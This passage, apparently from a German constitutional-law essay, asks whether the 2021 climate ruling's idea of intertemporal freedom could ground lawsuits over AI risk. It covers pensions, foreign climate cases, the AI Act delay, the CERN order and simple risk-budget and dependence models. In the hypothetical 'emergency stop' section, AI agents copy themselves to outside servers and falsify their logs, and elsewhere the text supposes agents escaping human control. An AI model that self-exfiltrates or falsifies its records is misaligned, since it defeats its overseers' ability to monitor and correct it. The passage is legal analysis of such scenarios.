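With *s* at 48%, the rate is 24% of wages if there are two contributors for every pensioner, and 32% if there are only one and a half. The actual rate in 2026 is lower, at 18.6%, partly because taxes pay for a large part of pensions and partly because many people retire with fewer than 45 years of contributions. But somebody still has to pay more if parliament guarantees *s* while the population ages.

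Parliament can do very little about *R*/*N* in the short run. Nearly everyone who will retire in 2045 is already an adult, and a child born today will not contribute much before then. But parliament can change *s* whenever it has a majority, as it did in the early 2000s with reforms that lowered the pension level over time. It can also raise the retirement age, which changes *R* and *N* together, or spend more tax money.

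A later parliament can therefore repeal the 2025 package. Nobody will undo the contributions and pensions already paid by then, but those payments do not determine what parliament must do next. By contrast, no later parliament can recover a carbon budget that its predecessors have used up.

The student would also have had difficulty establishing the underlying duty. Art. 20(1) of the Basic Law describes Germany as a "social" state, and the court has derived from human dignity a right to the minimum a person needs to live on. Neither requires parliament to keep pensions at 48% of wages, so neither forces it to raise contributions in 2045. Raising them would be a political choice, so in the terms of the climate ruling, the package affects later freedom in fact but not in law.

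The student also feared a different kind of harm. The climate complainants feared that the state would forbid them to do things, while he mainly feared a poor return on his contributions. Having to contribute restricts his freedom today, so he can challenge it as an ordinary interference without any new theory. The future part of his complaint concerns money that the state might not pay him. A worker who objected to the contributions she will have to make in the 2040s would fit the theory better, though she would face the same problems with reversibility and the underlying duty.

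### Kirchhof's case for extending it

Whether the theory covers social insurance is disputed. Gregor Kirchhof, a law professor in Augsburg, concluded soon after the climate ruling that it requires fundamental reform of health, long-term care and pension insurance (*Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung*, 2022). He starts from the general principle that if the state sets a course today that will certainly lead to violations of fundamental rights later, it must respect those rights now.

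He sees two largely irreversible developments in social insurance, one that follows from the old decision to finance it on a pay-as-you-go basis and another that is the ageing of the population. Together they create what he calls an "intertemporal budget". The next generation already has to repay public debt, renew infrastructure, store nuclear waste and deal with climate change, so he thinks the present generation should give it more room and not burden it further.

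His argument is stronger than the simple formula suggests. Parliament cannot set *s* quite as freely as it sets a speed limit, because the Basic Law protects pension entitlements as property. A court will defend the claim of someone who has contributed for forty years, at least against abrupt cuts. Each year of contributions creates new claims that limit what a future parliament can do, and one could call this a kind of budget.

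Still, the protection of property allows proportionate cuts, and a pension system takes in new money every month. If wages or employment rise, the same contribution rate pays for higher pensions. The climate budget is not replenished in this way. Many economists are very worried about German pensions, but someone who shares that worry can still think parliament is able to solve the problem at any time, even if doing so is politically difficult.

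Kirchhof himself finds that the theory sets no direct limits on public debt. That seems right, since a state can refinance a debt when it falls due, and the debt is easier to bear if the economy has grown by then. The Basic Law also has its own detailed limits on borrowing, so judges have less reason to derive further limits from the freedom of action.

The court's other Senate could have connected the climate ruling to public borrowing in November 2023, when it struck down a budget law that had moved €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. Verfassungsblog's *Eine verpasste Chance* (2023) criticises the judges for interpreting the borrowing rules narrowly without developing them in light of the climate ruling. The criticism is understandable, because spending on climate measures today could make later restrictions milder. But members of parliament brought the case to enforce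 the state's borrowing limits, and no citizen was complaining about lost freedom, so the omission is weak evidence of how far the theory extends.

The pension order is better evidence, and it counts against Kirchhof's argument, the most prominent attempt to extend the theory to new subjects. Even his argument might not help someone suing over AI. It concerns a course that will *certainly* lead to violations, a condition that AI risk clearly fails, whereas the court in the climate case accepted a considerable risk as enough.

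### Courts outside Germany

Courts in other countries have reached similar results, but mostly through the duty to protect. The closest parallel comes from South Korea, whose Framework Act on Carbon Neutrality had almost the same defect as the German Act. It required a cut in emissions by 2030 and neutrality by 2050 but set no quantified targets for the years between. Children and other citizens brought complaints, and on 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court of Korea held unanimously that the missing targets for 2031 to 2049 violated the constitution. It left the 2030 target in place and gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to amend the law.

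The Korean judges shared the German concern about timing. They thought a law that set no targets for two decades would shift an excessive burden into the future, and they noted that future generations can hardly take part in today's politics. But they did not need the idea of an advance interference-like effect, because Article 35 of the Korean constitution gives people a right to a healthy environment, which the state must protect. The court asked whether the law offered at least minimum protection and found that it did not for the later years. It also held that parliament had to settle such an essential matter by statute.

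The Korean court issued roughly the same order as the German court, but on a legal basis the German court had rejected. This suggests that the approach Jahn would have preferred in Germany can work, at least under a constitution with an explicit environmental right.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach on 9 April 2024, in a case that an association of older Swiss women brought against Switzerland. It found a violation of the right to private and family life, partly because Switzerland had not quantified its remaining emissions through a carbon budget or in some other way. The judges wanted intermediate targets so that later generations would not bear a disproportionate burden. They, too, treated this as part of the state's duty to protect people. The decision matters for Germany because Germany is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

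The rulings on Swiss and Korean climate policy make the German theory look less necessary than it did in 2021, because they show that a court can require a plan for later years without treating the lack of one as an interference with freedom. However, both courts dealt with a danger that scientists had measured for decades and that governments had promised to limit by particular dates. The Swiss and Korean governments had largely set the standard the judges applied to them, and no government has made a comparable promise about AI.

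### What the refusals mean for an AI claim

None of the decisions above concerns AI, so their effect on an AI claim has to be inferred. The order on the state laws is probably the most damaging. It shows that the claimant needs a duty that binds the legislature she is suing and is definite enough to limit what that legislature may allow. If she could rely only on a general responsibility for people's safety, she would be in the same position as the young people who sued the states. Her position would be worse in one respect, because the EU has made much of the law on AI. The Bundestag could reply, as Brandenburg might have, that its omissions could be corrected by another legislature, which sets the limits.

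The speed-limit order seems a less serious problem, because the court's rule rests on the fact that emissions are interchangeable, and dangerous uses of AI often aren't. Suppose a claimant attacks a law that allows a ministry to run part of the power grid with AI agents. The government would answer that this is one measure among many. But if the agents escape human control, stricter rules for AI in hospitals will not restore control over them. The court also said that complaints must "in principle" attack the total, which leaves room for exceptions. A claimant could argue for one where a single decision might cause irreversible harm by itself.

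The student's pension burden was fairly certain but reversible, because demographers can predict the number of German pensioners in 2045 quite accurately and parliament can still change what each of them receives. An AI claimant would be relying on a loss of control that may never occur but that, if it did, might leave no parliament able to change anything. No court applying the theory has yet had to decide whether a burden that is irreversible but far from certain is enough.

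The foreign rulings suggest that a claimant should base her case on the duty to protect, although German judges would have to review compliance with it more closely than they did in 2021. She might make a modest request, such as a statutory plan for how the state would keep or regain control of the AI systems it relies on. The Korean and Strasbourg judges were willing to order planning even where they left the choice of measures to politicians.

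## Linking a present state decision to restrictions the constitution would later demand

Even a request for a plan has to start from something the state has done. The climate complainants could point to the provisions that fixed Germany's emissions up to 2030. A claimant in an AI case has to choose what to challenge, and her choice largely determines how strictly the judges will review it. She then has to explain who will later restrict her freedom and which part of the constitution will require them to do so.

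### Choosing a decision to attack

The closest parallel to the Climate Change Act would be a German statute that permits powerful AI for some years and leaves the rules for later years open. No such statute exists, but suppose the Bundestag let public authorities hand decisions about taxes, benefits and the power grid to AI agents until 2032, and provided only that the government would regulate the following years by ordinance. A claimant could challenge this statute in the Federal Constitutional Court without going through the lower courts first.

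Critics doubt that such a permission interferes with anyone's freedom. Mosbacher (2023), in *Die Grundrechte zwischen Eingriffsabwehrrecht und Schutzpflicht*, points out that the emission amounts in the Climate Change Act limited what private companies could do. The state neither caused nor promoted their emissions, so in his view the case belonged under the state's duty to protect. The court nevertheless treated the limits as permissions, and a claimant in an AI case needs it to do so again. The imagined statute would help her because the authorities themselves would be using the agents. Mosbacher refers to a similar distinction in climate law, where the answer may change for emissions from traffic on state-operated roads.

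The most topical target is the EU's postponement of existing duties under its AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee the systems. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run the electricity supply. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported when the amendment entered into force in July 2026.

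A claimant could argue that lawmakers had already decided people needed this protection by a certain date. The delay may also have lasting effects, because under the AI Act's transitional rules, a system already in use when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A later start therefore leaves more systems exempt from the duties unless they are significantly redesigned.

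But most of the postponed duties do not serve her purpose. The AI Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025 and requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The postponed rules on human oversight mainly concern passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI. The sixteen-month delay is also short compared with the two decades that the Climate Change Act left almost unregulated.

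Jurisdiction is an even bigger obstacle. Some complainants in the 2021 case objected to a rule that let Germany transfer unused emission allowances to other EU states. The Federal Constitutional Court remarked that this rule came from an EU regulation, which it does not in principle review. It could review the Climate Change Act because EU law did not fully determine the Act's content. The Digital Omnibus is itself EU law, so a German complaint against it would probably fail at the outset.

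The EU courts are hardly more promising. In *Carvalho*, the EU's General Court turned away a challenge to EU climate law because a measure must affect claimants differently from everyone else. The German court expressly distinguished its approach from this case law. A claimant should therefore look for decisions that the AI Act leaves to Germany. The Act does not cover military uses or national security, and it does not determine whether a German ministry uses AI at all.

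Two complaints against the 2024 amendment of the Climate Change Act suggest how to respond if the Bundestag weakened or postponed a duty of its own. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) argues that an amendment must raise the Act's ambition and may not lower it. The complaint published by the solar energy association SFV (2024) challenges the amended provisions under the intertemporal guarantee of freedom and, separately, parliament's failure to improve the law. An AI claimant could bring the same two challenges, so that one might survive if the court rejected the other.

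Funding or buying a technology involves the state more directly than permitting it does. A ministry that pays to train a powerful model, or replaces its case workers with AI agents, helps create the danger. This mattered in a case about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Germany was one of CERN's twenty member states and, as the Bundestag's research service noted, helped finance the collider.

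The complainant, a German living in Zurich, feared that CERN's experiments would create small black holes and, at worst, destroy the Earth in less than five years. She wanted the government to press CERN to stay at the energy levels of older accelerators. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to accept her complaint because she had not coherently shown that any danger existed (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

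But paragraph 13 of that order could be very useful to a claimant in an AI case. It concerns catastrophic or even apocalyptic harm that scientists discuss as possible, or at least cannot completely rule out. The state must take suitable precautions against such harm and refrain from taking part in the risky conduct itself.

Funding decisions have drawbacks too. The claimant would normally have to go through the administrative courts first, as the CERN complainant did. A single contract may also look trivial next to what private companies are doing, which was roughly the problem in the speed-limit case. And paying for a model does not determine what the state will have to restrict later unless people come to depend on that model.

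A constitutional complaint is weakest when it challenges pure inaction. The oldest climate complaint initially did so, but the complainants redirected it at the Climate Change Act once parliament had passed it. The court held that they could then no longer challenge a failure to act in addition to the Act (para. 95). Once a law exists, the claim that parliament should have done more becomes a criticism of the law's provisions, which judges can examine directly.

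The federal government had argued for an even stricter test, under which a complaint about legislative inaction requires an express mandate in the Basic Law that largely defines what parliament must do (Bundesverfassungsgericht order, German text, para. 55). The Basic Law contains no such mandate for AI. If parliament has done nothing, it has also not fixed how much freedom will remain later, so the claimant could rely only on the state's duty to protect. And because the AI Act exists, she could hardly say that the field has no rules.

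A complainant's best target would probably be a German law or programme that makes public services depend on AI for years and includes no plan for running them without it. In that case the state itself is acting, and EU law leaves it considerable discretion. The dependence would also make any later restriction much harder to bear.

### An emergency stop for AI

Suppose that in 2035 most German hospitals use AI agents built on the same model to allocate beds, check prescriptions and schedule operations, and that banks use them to approve payments. Researchers discover that the agents have been copying themselves to outside servers and falsifying their logs. The government concludes that it cannot protect the population while the agents are running, and orders every operator to switch them off within two days. Surgeons postpone operations because nobody can reconstruct the schedules. Card payments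 fail, and shops that no longer accept cash have to close.

This is the closest parallel to the "emergency stop" that the climate complainants feared. After the shutdown, the state might also limit how much computing power anyone can buy, and inspectors might search data centres, company networks and even private homes to keep copies of the agents from running elsewhere. A claimant could name the rights at stake more precisely than the climate complainants could, including the inviolability of the home (Art. 13), the privacy of telecommunications (Art. 10) and the freedom to practise an occupation (Art. 12).

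The order would be addressed to hospitals and banks, but their patients and customers could probably object to it too. Mosbacher describes a modern understanding in which the state interferes with freedom whenever its conduct makes protected behaviour harder or impossible. How much patients and customers lose depends on the alternatives, as in the climate case. A hospital whose staff can still plan operations by hand may lose an afternoon, while one that dismissed those staff in 2030 may have to turn patients away for weeks.

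The theory applies only if the shutdown would be lawful when it came, since people could challenge an unlawful one at the time, as Mosbacher points out. The more dangerous the agents turned out to be in 2035, the less likely the patients' complaints would be to succeed.

A court might doubt that the constitution would require a shutdown. Switching off hospital systems can also kill people, so the state would owe protection to patients endangered by a shutdown as well as to those endangered by the agents. It might lawfully leave the agents running in intensive care and remove them everywhere else. In the climate case, by contrast, the constitution required eventual climate neutrality whichever route parliament took. The AI claimant would have to show that any lawful response would include severe restrictions, though she would not have to predict the exact measure.

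Mosbacher also reads the ruling as requiring near-certainty that restrictions will come, even if nobody yet knows which freedoms they will affect. Near-certainty was easy to show for CO2, since Germany would have to prohibit most emissions sooner or later, but in the hospital example the agents might never misbehave.

### When others take the freedom away

In many of the scenarios that worry AI researchers, people would lose freedom without any restriction by the German state. AI agents that nobody can switch off might disrupt the power supply, a company that controls indispensable systems might dictate terms to its customers, or a foreign power with much stronger AI might dictate terms to Germany.

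Lindner (2024), in *Freiheit in der Klimakrise*, makes the same distinction for climate change. He calls it a factual loss of freedom if people can't ski because there is no snow, and a normative loss if the law restricts them, for example if the EU bans the registration of new cars with combustion engines. The court's 2021 theory is about normative losses, so someone who fears a factual loss has to rely on the duty to protect.

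Under the lenient test for that duty (para. 152), judges object only if measures are missing, manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fall significantly short of the goal. The Federal Constitutional Court said that reducing emissions without aiming at climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, because the planet would keep warming, and that letting climate change run its course and only adapting to it would be completely inadequate.

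If a government responded to the danger of uncontrollable AI agents only by requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines, the measure would be manifestly unsuitable. If it only rehearsed for emergencies and did nothing to prevent them, its response might be completely inadequate. Germany is in neither position, because the AI Act requires at least some prevention. A claimant could still argue that the existing rules fall significantly short. But in 2021 the court gave parliament considerable leeway because the scientific estimates were uncertain, and estimates of AI risk are far more uncertain.

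The government might add that the leading developers are in the United States and China, but this would not be a complete answer. The court held in the climate ruling that Germany still had a duty to protect even though it could not stop warming alone, and that it had to seek international solutions (para. 149). For AI, this might mean a duty to negotiate, which would be hard to enforce because courts usually leave foreign policy to the government.

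The CERN order makes the test somewhat stricter for extreme harm. The greater the potential harm to life or health, the lower the probability needed to trigger the duty to protect (para. 12). Authorities also have a heightened responsibility when they enter scientifically unexplored territory, and must gather information as broadly as possible (para. 11). A claimant could therefore ask whether the government has ever properly assessed the risk of losing control of the AI systems it buys. The Bundestag's research service describes a comparable standard for parliament, whose forecasts must rest on a proper assessment of the available material.

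A complainant challenging a state decision on AI would need a stronger case than the CERN complainant, whom the judges found "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as quoted in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). According to the order, isolated warnings are not enough. Even the scientists who shared her fears said only that nobody had refuted their models, while most physicists thought the models' assumptions were impossible.

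Warnings about AI have much broader support, although experts disagree about them too. But the Bundesverfassungsgericht also held that the executive is responsible for weighing competing scientific opinions (para. 20). A government that has examined the evidence responsibly can therefore side with the more optimistic experts, at least where they have good reasons.

### When nobody is left

Human extinction would end everyone's freedom, but the intertemporal guarantee of freedom would not apply. It protects people who will live under later restrictions, and nobody would survive to do so. Only the right to life in Art. 2(2) fits this case, and a claimant would have to assert it while still alive.

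That might not weaken her position. Under the CERN order, an apocalyptic event must be practically excluded as a possible consequence of a scientific project, given the state of science and technology (para. 12). This test is much stricter than asking whether protection falls significantly short. The judges also did not make the complainant wait for her main proceedings to end, partly because by then the accelerator would have reached the energy she feared, and the loss of her rights would have been final (para. 8).

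It is doubtful that AI companies could meet this standard, since some experts consider extinction plausible. But the court also said in its order that everyone in a technological society has to accept risks too remote to raise reasonable doubt, and that judges may not demand so much certainty that basic research becomes impossible. Companies selling a commercial product could rely less on the freedom of research than CERN could, but a court would still hesitate to stop an entire industry based on one sentence in a case that the complainant lost.

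### Should the theory cover factual losses?

All this may seem artificial to the people affected. A woman who can't pay for her groceries probably doesn't care whether the government or rogue agents switched off the payment system. The environmental lawyer Felix Ekardt, whose work Mosbacher discusses, argues that every fundamental right also covers the real conditions people need to exercise it, such as a liveable climate, and that the state must protect these conditions against third parties. His theory could support her, and a power supply under human control could be such a condition.

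A theory Dietrich Murswiek developed in the 1980s would allow one to go further and treat factual losses as interference by the state. In his view, the state permits whatever it does not forbid, and because citizens may not use force against permitted conduct, the state obliges them to tolerate it. Under this theory, if parliament failed to forbid a dangerous AI system, it would interfere with the freedom of everyone the system harmed and would have to justify this under the strict test.

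Mosbacher rejects this theory. German civil law generally allows people to claim damages or demand an end to a disturbance even if no statute specifically forbids the conduct, so they don't have to tolerate everything the state hasn't banned. He also objects that the theory would make the state responsible for all private behaviour, and people would need a law to permit whatever they did. That would reverse the basic assumption that citizens are free unless the state has good reason to restrict them.

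His point about civil law is less convincing for some AI harms. A customer can sue the bank whose AI system wrongly froze her account, but there may be no one to sue if an agent has escaped and nobody operates it any more. This shows only that the state needs to provide other protection, and does not make the agent's conduct an act of the state.

Mosbacher reports that the court also kept to its distinction in a later decision, defending the theory as essentially about future state interference. Extending the theory to factual losses would remove that limit and bring nearly every future danger, from pandemics to foreign invasion, under the strict test.

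Lindner's alternative is more promising. He thinks the court's construction is needlessly complicated and fits poorly with the rest of German fundamental rights law, so he proposes instead a duty to protect future freedom, which individuals could enforce in court and which would justify restrictions today. He designed it for future climate restrictions and admits that it is unusual because it protects people against the state itself. A duty to protect normally covers harm from other sources, so his proposal could include factual losses without much difficulty.

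The claimant would then lose the full proportionality test that made *Neubauer* attractive. Lindner, much like Calliess, would instead have the court ask whether the state had provided at least sufficient protection. For harm from private or foreign AI systems, this seems better than calling every such harm an interference. If a public authority runs the AI system, the claimant may not need an extension, because she can challenge the authority's own conduct.

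### Which duty would compel the state?

A claimant who relies on the emergency-stop scenario still has to identify the duty that would force the state to act. The strongest candidate is the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2(2). The Federal Constitutional Court has held that the state's duty to protect under this right covers the future as well as the present, and is particularly important where processes are irreversible (para. 146). In 2021, however, the court used this duty only to reinforce Article 20a, and the claimant would be relying on it alone.

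In the climate ruling, the judges accepted that even if the world warmed by 2°C, Germany might be able to protect people's health sufficiently by adapting, for example by keeping cities cool and restoring floodplains. The government could similarly reply that backup systems and emergency staff make it unnecessary to restrict AI itself. Art. 2(2) would also be of little help against a permanent regime that kept everyone alive and healthy.

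Human dignity (Art. 1(1)) fits such a regime better. Some of the climate complainants argued that it imposes a duty to preserve the conditions in which people can shape their own lives, and warned that continuing as before would constrain future decision-makers. The government replied that German constitutional law contained no such duty, and the Bundestag thought that dignity required no more climate protection than the right to life did.

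The court left the scope of the right open, but paragraph 114 gives an example of when a separate guarantee of minimum ecological standards could matter. In an environment that had become toxic, the state might protect life, health and property by adapting, yet be unable to preserve the conditions for social, cultural and political life. Something similar might happen if AI systems provided everyone with food and medicine but permanently took all political decisions out of human hands.

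Dignity has drawbacks as an underlying duty, though. In 2021 the court saw no breach of any such guarantee, for much the same reasons that it saw no breach of the duty to protect. In *Verfassungsänderung durch die Hintertür*, Calliess (2021) criticises the court for defining the ecological minimum too narrowly to require a precautionary distance from dangerous limits. Dignity is also absolute in German law, so courts do not balance it against other interests. The climate duty gained weight gradually as warming progressed, but a violation of dignity either exists or does not, so it is hard to argue that each step towards dependence on AI increases the pressure to restrict it.

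Article 20a would provide the gradual pressure, but its wording covers only nature and animals. Some harm from AI would qualify, such as the loss of wild species to a disease someone designed with an AI system, but the failure of a payment system would not. A claimant might argue that the article's purpose of protecting future generations extends to AI.

German constitutional history counts against that argument. Calliess recalls that a cross-party proposal in 2008 to add an Article 20b on fairness between generations did not win the two-thirds majority that a constitutional amendment requires. If judges read a general duty to future generations into Article 20a, they would be making the amendment themselves. The right to vote may be a more suitable basis for protecting against a loss of democratic choices.

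Article 2(2) therefore remains the best choice for most AI claims. It covers the scenarios in which people might die, and the CERN order gives it a precautionary element similar to that of Article 20a. But it does not specify when the state would have to start restricting AI.

### What could replace the Paris target

The temperature limit filled this gap in the climate case. The judges emphasised that scientists cannot decide how much warming to allow, because this is a value judgment (para. 160). Computer scientists likewise cannot decide whether an annual risk of 0.1% of losing control of AI is acceptable, even if they could measure it.

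Existing AI law does not settle the question. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it sets no overall limit on how much risk may remain. The temperature goal also counted as the Bundestag's own reading of the German constitution, which the AI Act cannot do because it is EU law.

An international agreement would come closer. The Paris limit began as a compromise between governments, and lawyers have since tried to make it stricter. In a March 2026 submission, Rechtsanwälte Günther argue that the International Court of Justice has declared the 1.5°C threshold binding under international law, although it is the preferred goal in the Paris text. If governments agreed on a limit for AI and the Bundestag adopted it, a German court could use it in much the same way.

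Parliament could also act alone, for example by providing that no public authority may depend on an AI system unless the authority can switch it off within a day without endangering lives. Officials could test this in an exercise, and a claimant could show that a hospital programme violated the rule. Parliament would not need to choose a probability, which nobody could verify at present. Following the climate ruling, the court might hold parliament to such a rule until parliament openly changed it, which unfortunately also gives politicians a reason not to adopt one.

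Without help from parliament, the claimant would have only the CERN standard, which requires the state to practically exclude apocalyptic harm. Judges formulated this limit themselves, but it does not allow a certain amount of danger now and require restrictions once that amount is used up. If she could prove that an AI system already violated the standard, she could demand that the state stop the danger immediately and would not need a theory about later restrictions.

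## Whether taking a risk can count as using up a budget

Most claimants could say only that an AI disaster might happen, perhaps this year and perhaps never. This leads to the main objection to applying the climate ruling to AI. Every tonne of CO2 emitted now reduces what people may emit later. But if AI systems could have escaped human control this year and didn't, next year seems to start where this one did. In that case, permissive AI policy shifts no burden onto anyone's future freedom, and the court's theory doesn't apply.

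Three simple models help test the objection: a budget that runs down, a gamble repeated every year, and a growing dependence on AI. The AI figures below are invented for illustration, because nobody can yet measure the annual risk of losing control.

### A budget of uncertain size

In the budget model, using more now always leaves less for later, even if nothing goes wrong. If 100 units have to last twenty years and people use 80 in the first ten, they have to get by on 2 a year afterwards, down from 8. Eifert (2021), in *Climate Change and Constitutional Law*, considers this the crucial point of the ruling. Germany has to become carbon-neutral anyway, so using more of the budget early "inevitably leads to more severe future restrictions".

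The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way even though climate scientists had not given it firm numbers. The IPCC's global budget was 420 gigatonnes for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, and paragraph 222 of the ruling lists the possible errors. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could change the figure by 400 gigatonnes in either direction. Uncertainty about past warming could change it by another 250, as could future emissions of other greenhouse gases. Thawing permafrost and methane from wetlands could reduce it by up to 100.

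The largest of these errors alone meant that the true budget could have been between 20 and 820 gigatonnes. The world was emitting about 42 gigatonnes a year at the time, so the budget might have lasted from under six months to almost twenty years.

Germany's share, at 1.1% of the world's population, would vary by 4.4 gigatonnes up or down. Its budget could then have been 2.3 or 11.1 gigatonnes instead of the 6.7 the Advisory Council had calculated. Germany would have used up the smaller budget years before 2030, but would have had almost 5 gigatonnes of the larger one left. The federal government argued that the estimates were too uncertain to support any conclusions.

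The judges disagreed because the errors ran in both directions, so the budget could just as well be smaller than the council thought (para. 228). They also held that Article 20a imposes a special duty of care on parliament where a decision could cause irreversible environmental harm. Parliament must then consider even indications of such harm, if they are sufficiently reliable (para. 229). A claimant in an AI case can't simply rely on this duty, because it comes from Article 20a.

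Her bigger problem is that everybody knew emissions would shrink the carbon budget, even though nobody knew its size. Whether Germany had 2.3 gigatonnes left or 11.1, each tonne emitted left it with one tonne less. Parliament could therefore be sure that it was shifting a burden into the future, though not how heavy that burden would be.

A budget calculated for a 67% chance of success accepts a one-in-three chance of failure. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the IPCC's figure was 580 gigatonnes, 160 more than for a two-in-three chance. Emitting those extra 160 gigatonnes would make failure more likely but not certain. Emitting CO2 is therefore also a way of taking risks, which makes the contrast with AI less sharp than it first appears. Parliament had chosen the temperature range, but the Advisory Council chose the 67% chance of success.

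A claimant can fairly argue that budgets and probabilities are not opposites, but she would still have to explain what lasting effect a risk has if it causes no harm. By contrast, CO2 emitted in 2021 will still be warming the planet in 2035, even if the climate proves less sensitive than scientists feared.

### A gamble that leaves no debt

Suppose that a permissive AI law creates a 1% annual risk of an irreversible loss of control. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times. The risk over ten years is therefore

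1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%.

Over thirty years it comes to 26%. No airline could sell tickets at such odds.

But if nothing has happened in the first ten years, people in the eleventh year face the same 1% risk that people faced in the first. If their parliament wants to reduce that risk, it doesn't need stricter rules than an earlier parliament would have needed.

They may even be slightly better off, because a safe decade is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose experts think the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, an average of 3%. Ten safe years have a 90% chance if the risk is 1%, but only a 60% chance if it is 5%. After such a decade, the experts should lower their average to about 2.6%.

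The CERN case is an example of how a risk can be taken without using up a budget. If the complainant had been right that the collider might create dangerous black holes, physicists would have been risking the planet when they raised its energy in 2010. The disaster did not happen, and nobody in 2026 has to do less physics because of that risk.

A claimant could reply that judges should assess the risk from today rather than from the eleventh year, because paragraph 192 of the climate ruling requires effects on future freedom to be proportionate "from the standpoint of today". Nobody knows today whether the loss will occur. Each year with a 1% risk of irreversible loss multiplies the chance that people will keep their freedom by 0.99. Ten such years lower the chance that they will still have it in the eleventh year to 90.4%, and no later parliament can raise that chance again. On average,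 future freedom therefore shrinks much as the carbon budget does.

The mathematics is correct, and it makes a very strong moral argument against gambling. Legally, however, paragraph 192 sets out when judges should assess a later restriction, so there has to be one to assess. In 90.4% of cases the gamble succeeds and no restriction follows, while in the other 9.6% people lose their freedom to AI systems nobody can control, rather than through restrictions the constitution requires the state to impose.

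Two sociologists, Barth and Lindemann (2024), describe the same feature of the ruling in *Intertemporale Freiheitssicherung und die Zukunft der Moderne*. On their reading, the court weighed the risk that the state itself would threaten freedom once it had to avert a catastrophe, not the risk that society takes by continuing to burn carbon. Even for the people who will live under the state's restrictions, the catastrophe is always still in the future.

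Barth and Lindemann go too far when they write that the court did not emphasise scientific uncertainty or irreversibility, since the judges discussed both at length. But they are right that the danger the judges weighed was the threat to future freedom. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe itself would be asking the court to weigh that catastrophe directly, which it avoided doing even for climate change.

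The gamble might instead end in an emergency stop ordered by the state. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that forces the government to switch off the AI systems in hospitals and banks. The later restriction would be a legal one, but it could come in the second year and affect the people who had permitted the systems. It would be no harsher in the twelfth year than in the second unless something else had changed.

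### A ceiling on total risk

A legal rule could turn the gamble into a budget. Suppose parliament decided that the total risk of an irreversible loss of control over thirty years may not exceed 10%. The chance of getting through all thirty years must then be at least 0.9. Ten years at 1% already reduce it to 0.904, so almost nothing is left for the remaining twenty. If *q* is the annual risk they can carry, then

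0.99^10 × (1 − *q*)^20 = 0.9,

and *q* is about 0.024%. The later years would have to be about forty times safer than the earlier ones. If parliament had spread the risk evenly, every year could have carried 0.35%.

A 10% ceiling on cumulative risk is a budget in the ordinary sense, because probabilities of survival multiply and their logarithms therefore add up. The whole budget is −ln 0.9, or 0.1054. Each year at 1% risk uses 0.01005, so ten such years use 95% of the budget. The Climate Change Act would have used a similar share of the German carbon budget by 2030, so a claimant who could point to such a ceiling on risk would have a case very much like *Neubauer*.

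A court seems unlikely to set the ceiling, though. In paragraph 207 of the climate ruling, the Federal Constitutional Court said that it is in principle not for judges to turn the open wording of Article 20a into warming limits or emission amounts. No article of the Basic Law would give judges even as much guidance on AI as Article 20a gives them on climate, so parliament would have to choose the ceiling.

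Parliament would also have to decide how much of the risk belongs to Germany. Suppose American and Chinese developers alone created a 10% risk over thirty years. It is unclear whether Germany would then have to ban every dangerous system or could argue that its own systems no longer matter. The court faced a similar question about CO2 and held that Germany could not avoid its obligation by arguing that nobody can determine its fair share (para. 225). That reasoning is convincing for emissions, because a tonne saved in Germany helps as much as a tonne saved anywhere else. But banning an AI system in Germany might not reduce the total risk at all if the system kept running in other countries.

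The ceiling also works as a budget only if risk that people have already survived still counts. In the eleventh year, a minister might tell the Bundestag that AI may carry an annual risk of no more than 0.024%, because the previous decade used up most of the allowance. An opposition member could then ask why people should accept much stricter rules because of a danger that has passed and harmed nobody. If the rules were about CO2, the minister could answer that past emissions are still in the atmosphere, but for AI risk she could cite only the statute.

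Parliament might therefore prefer a ceiling that covers only future risk, so that at any moment the planned risk for the next thirty years may not exceed 10%. But a parliament could plan ten years at 1% a year followed by twenty at 0.024% a year. After ten years, its successor could start again with a full allowance and adopt the same plan, and so could the next. Each would have complied with the ceiling when it made its plan, yet the country would have run a 26% risk over thirty years.

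A fixed limit of 0.35% for every year would close the loophole, and it seems the most sensible rule. But it would do little to support a claim about future freedom, because what happens this year does not change next year's limit. If the state exceeded the limit, people could object immediately.

This leaves the claimant with a ceiling that counts past risk, and that ceiling might not last. She can argue that, as of today, all thirty years lie ahead and that leaving almost nothing for the last twenty is unfair. But in the climate case, the court allowed parliament to weaken its temperature goal if sufficiently substantiated research showed that warming was less harmful than feared (para. 212). After ten years without a disaster, a later parliament would have at least the beginnings of a similar argument. If it could raise the ceiling that easily, present law would not have irreversibly fixed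 the strict rules that follow the first decade.

### How dependence accumulates

In the dependence model, a burden builds up even if every gamble turns out well, because hospitals, banks, power companies and public authorities hand more and more of their work to AI. Reliance is the share of essential services that would stop if the AI systems had to be removed. Replacing the systems takes time because it requires training staff, restoring or writing other software, and testing whether everything works together.

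Suppose a country can convert 5 percentage points of its essential services each year. If reliance is 10%, it can leave in two years. If reliance is 60%, it needs twelve. More generally, with reliance *D*, a conversion rate *r* and *T* years to leave, the share of services that still has no substitute at the end is

*D* − *r* × *T*,

or zero if the result is negative. With reliance at 60% and three years to leave, 45 points of essential services have no substitute. The table assumes that reliance starts at 10% and grows by 5 points a year.

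| Years of growth | Reliance on AI | Time needed for an orderly exit | Services without a substitute after a forced exit in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2 years | none |
| 5 | 35% | 7 years | 20 points |
| 10 | 60% | 12 years | 45 points |

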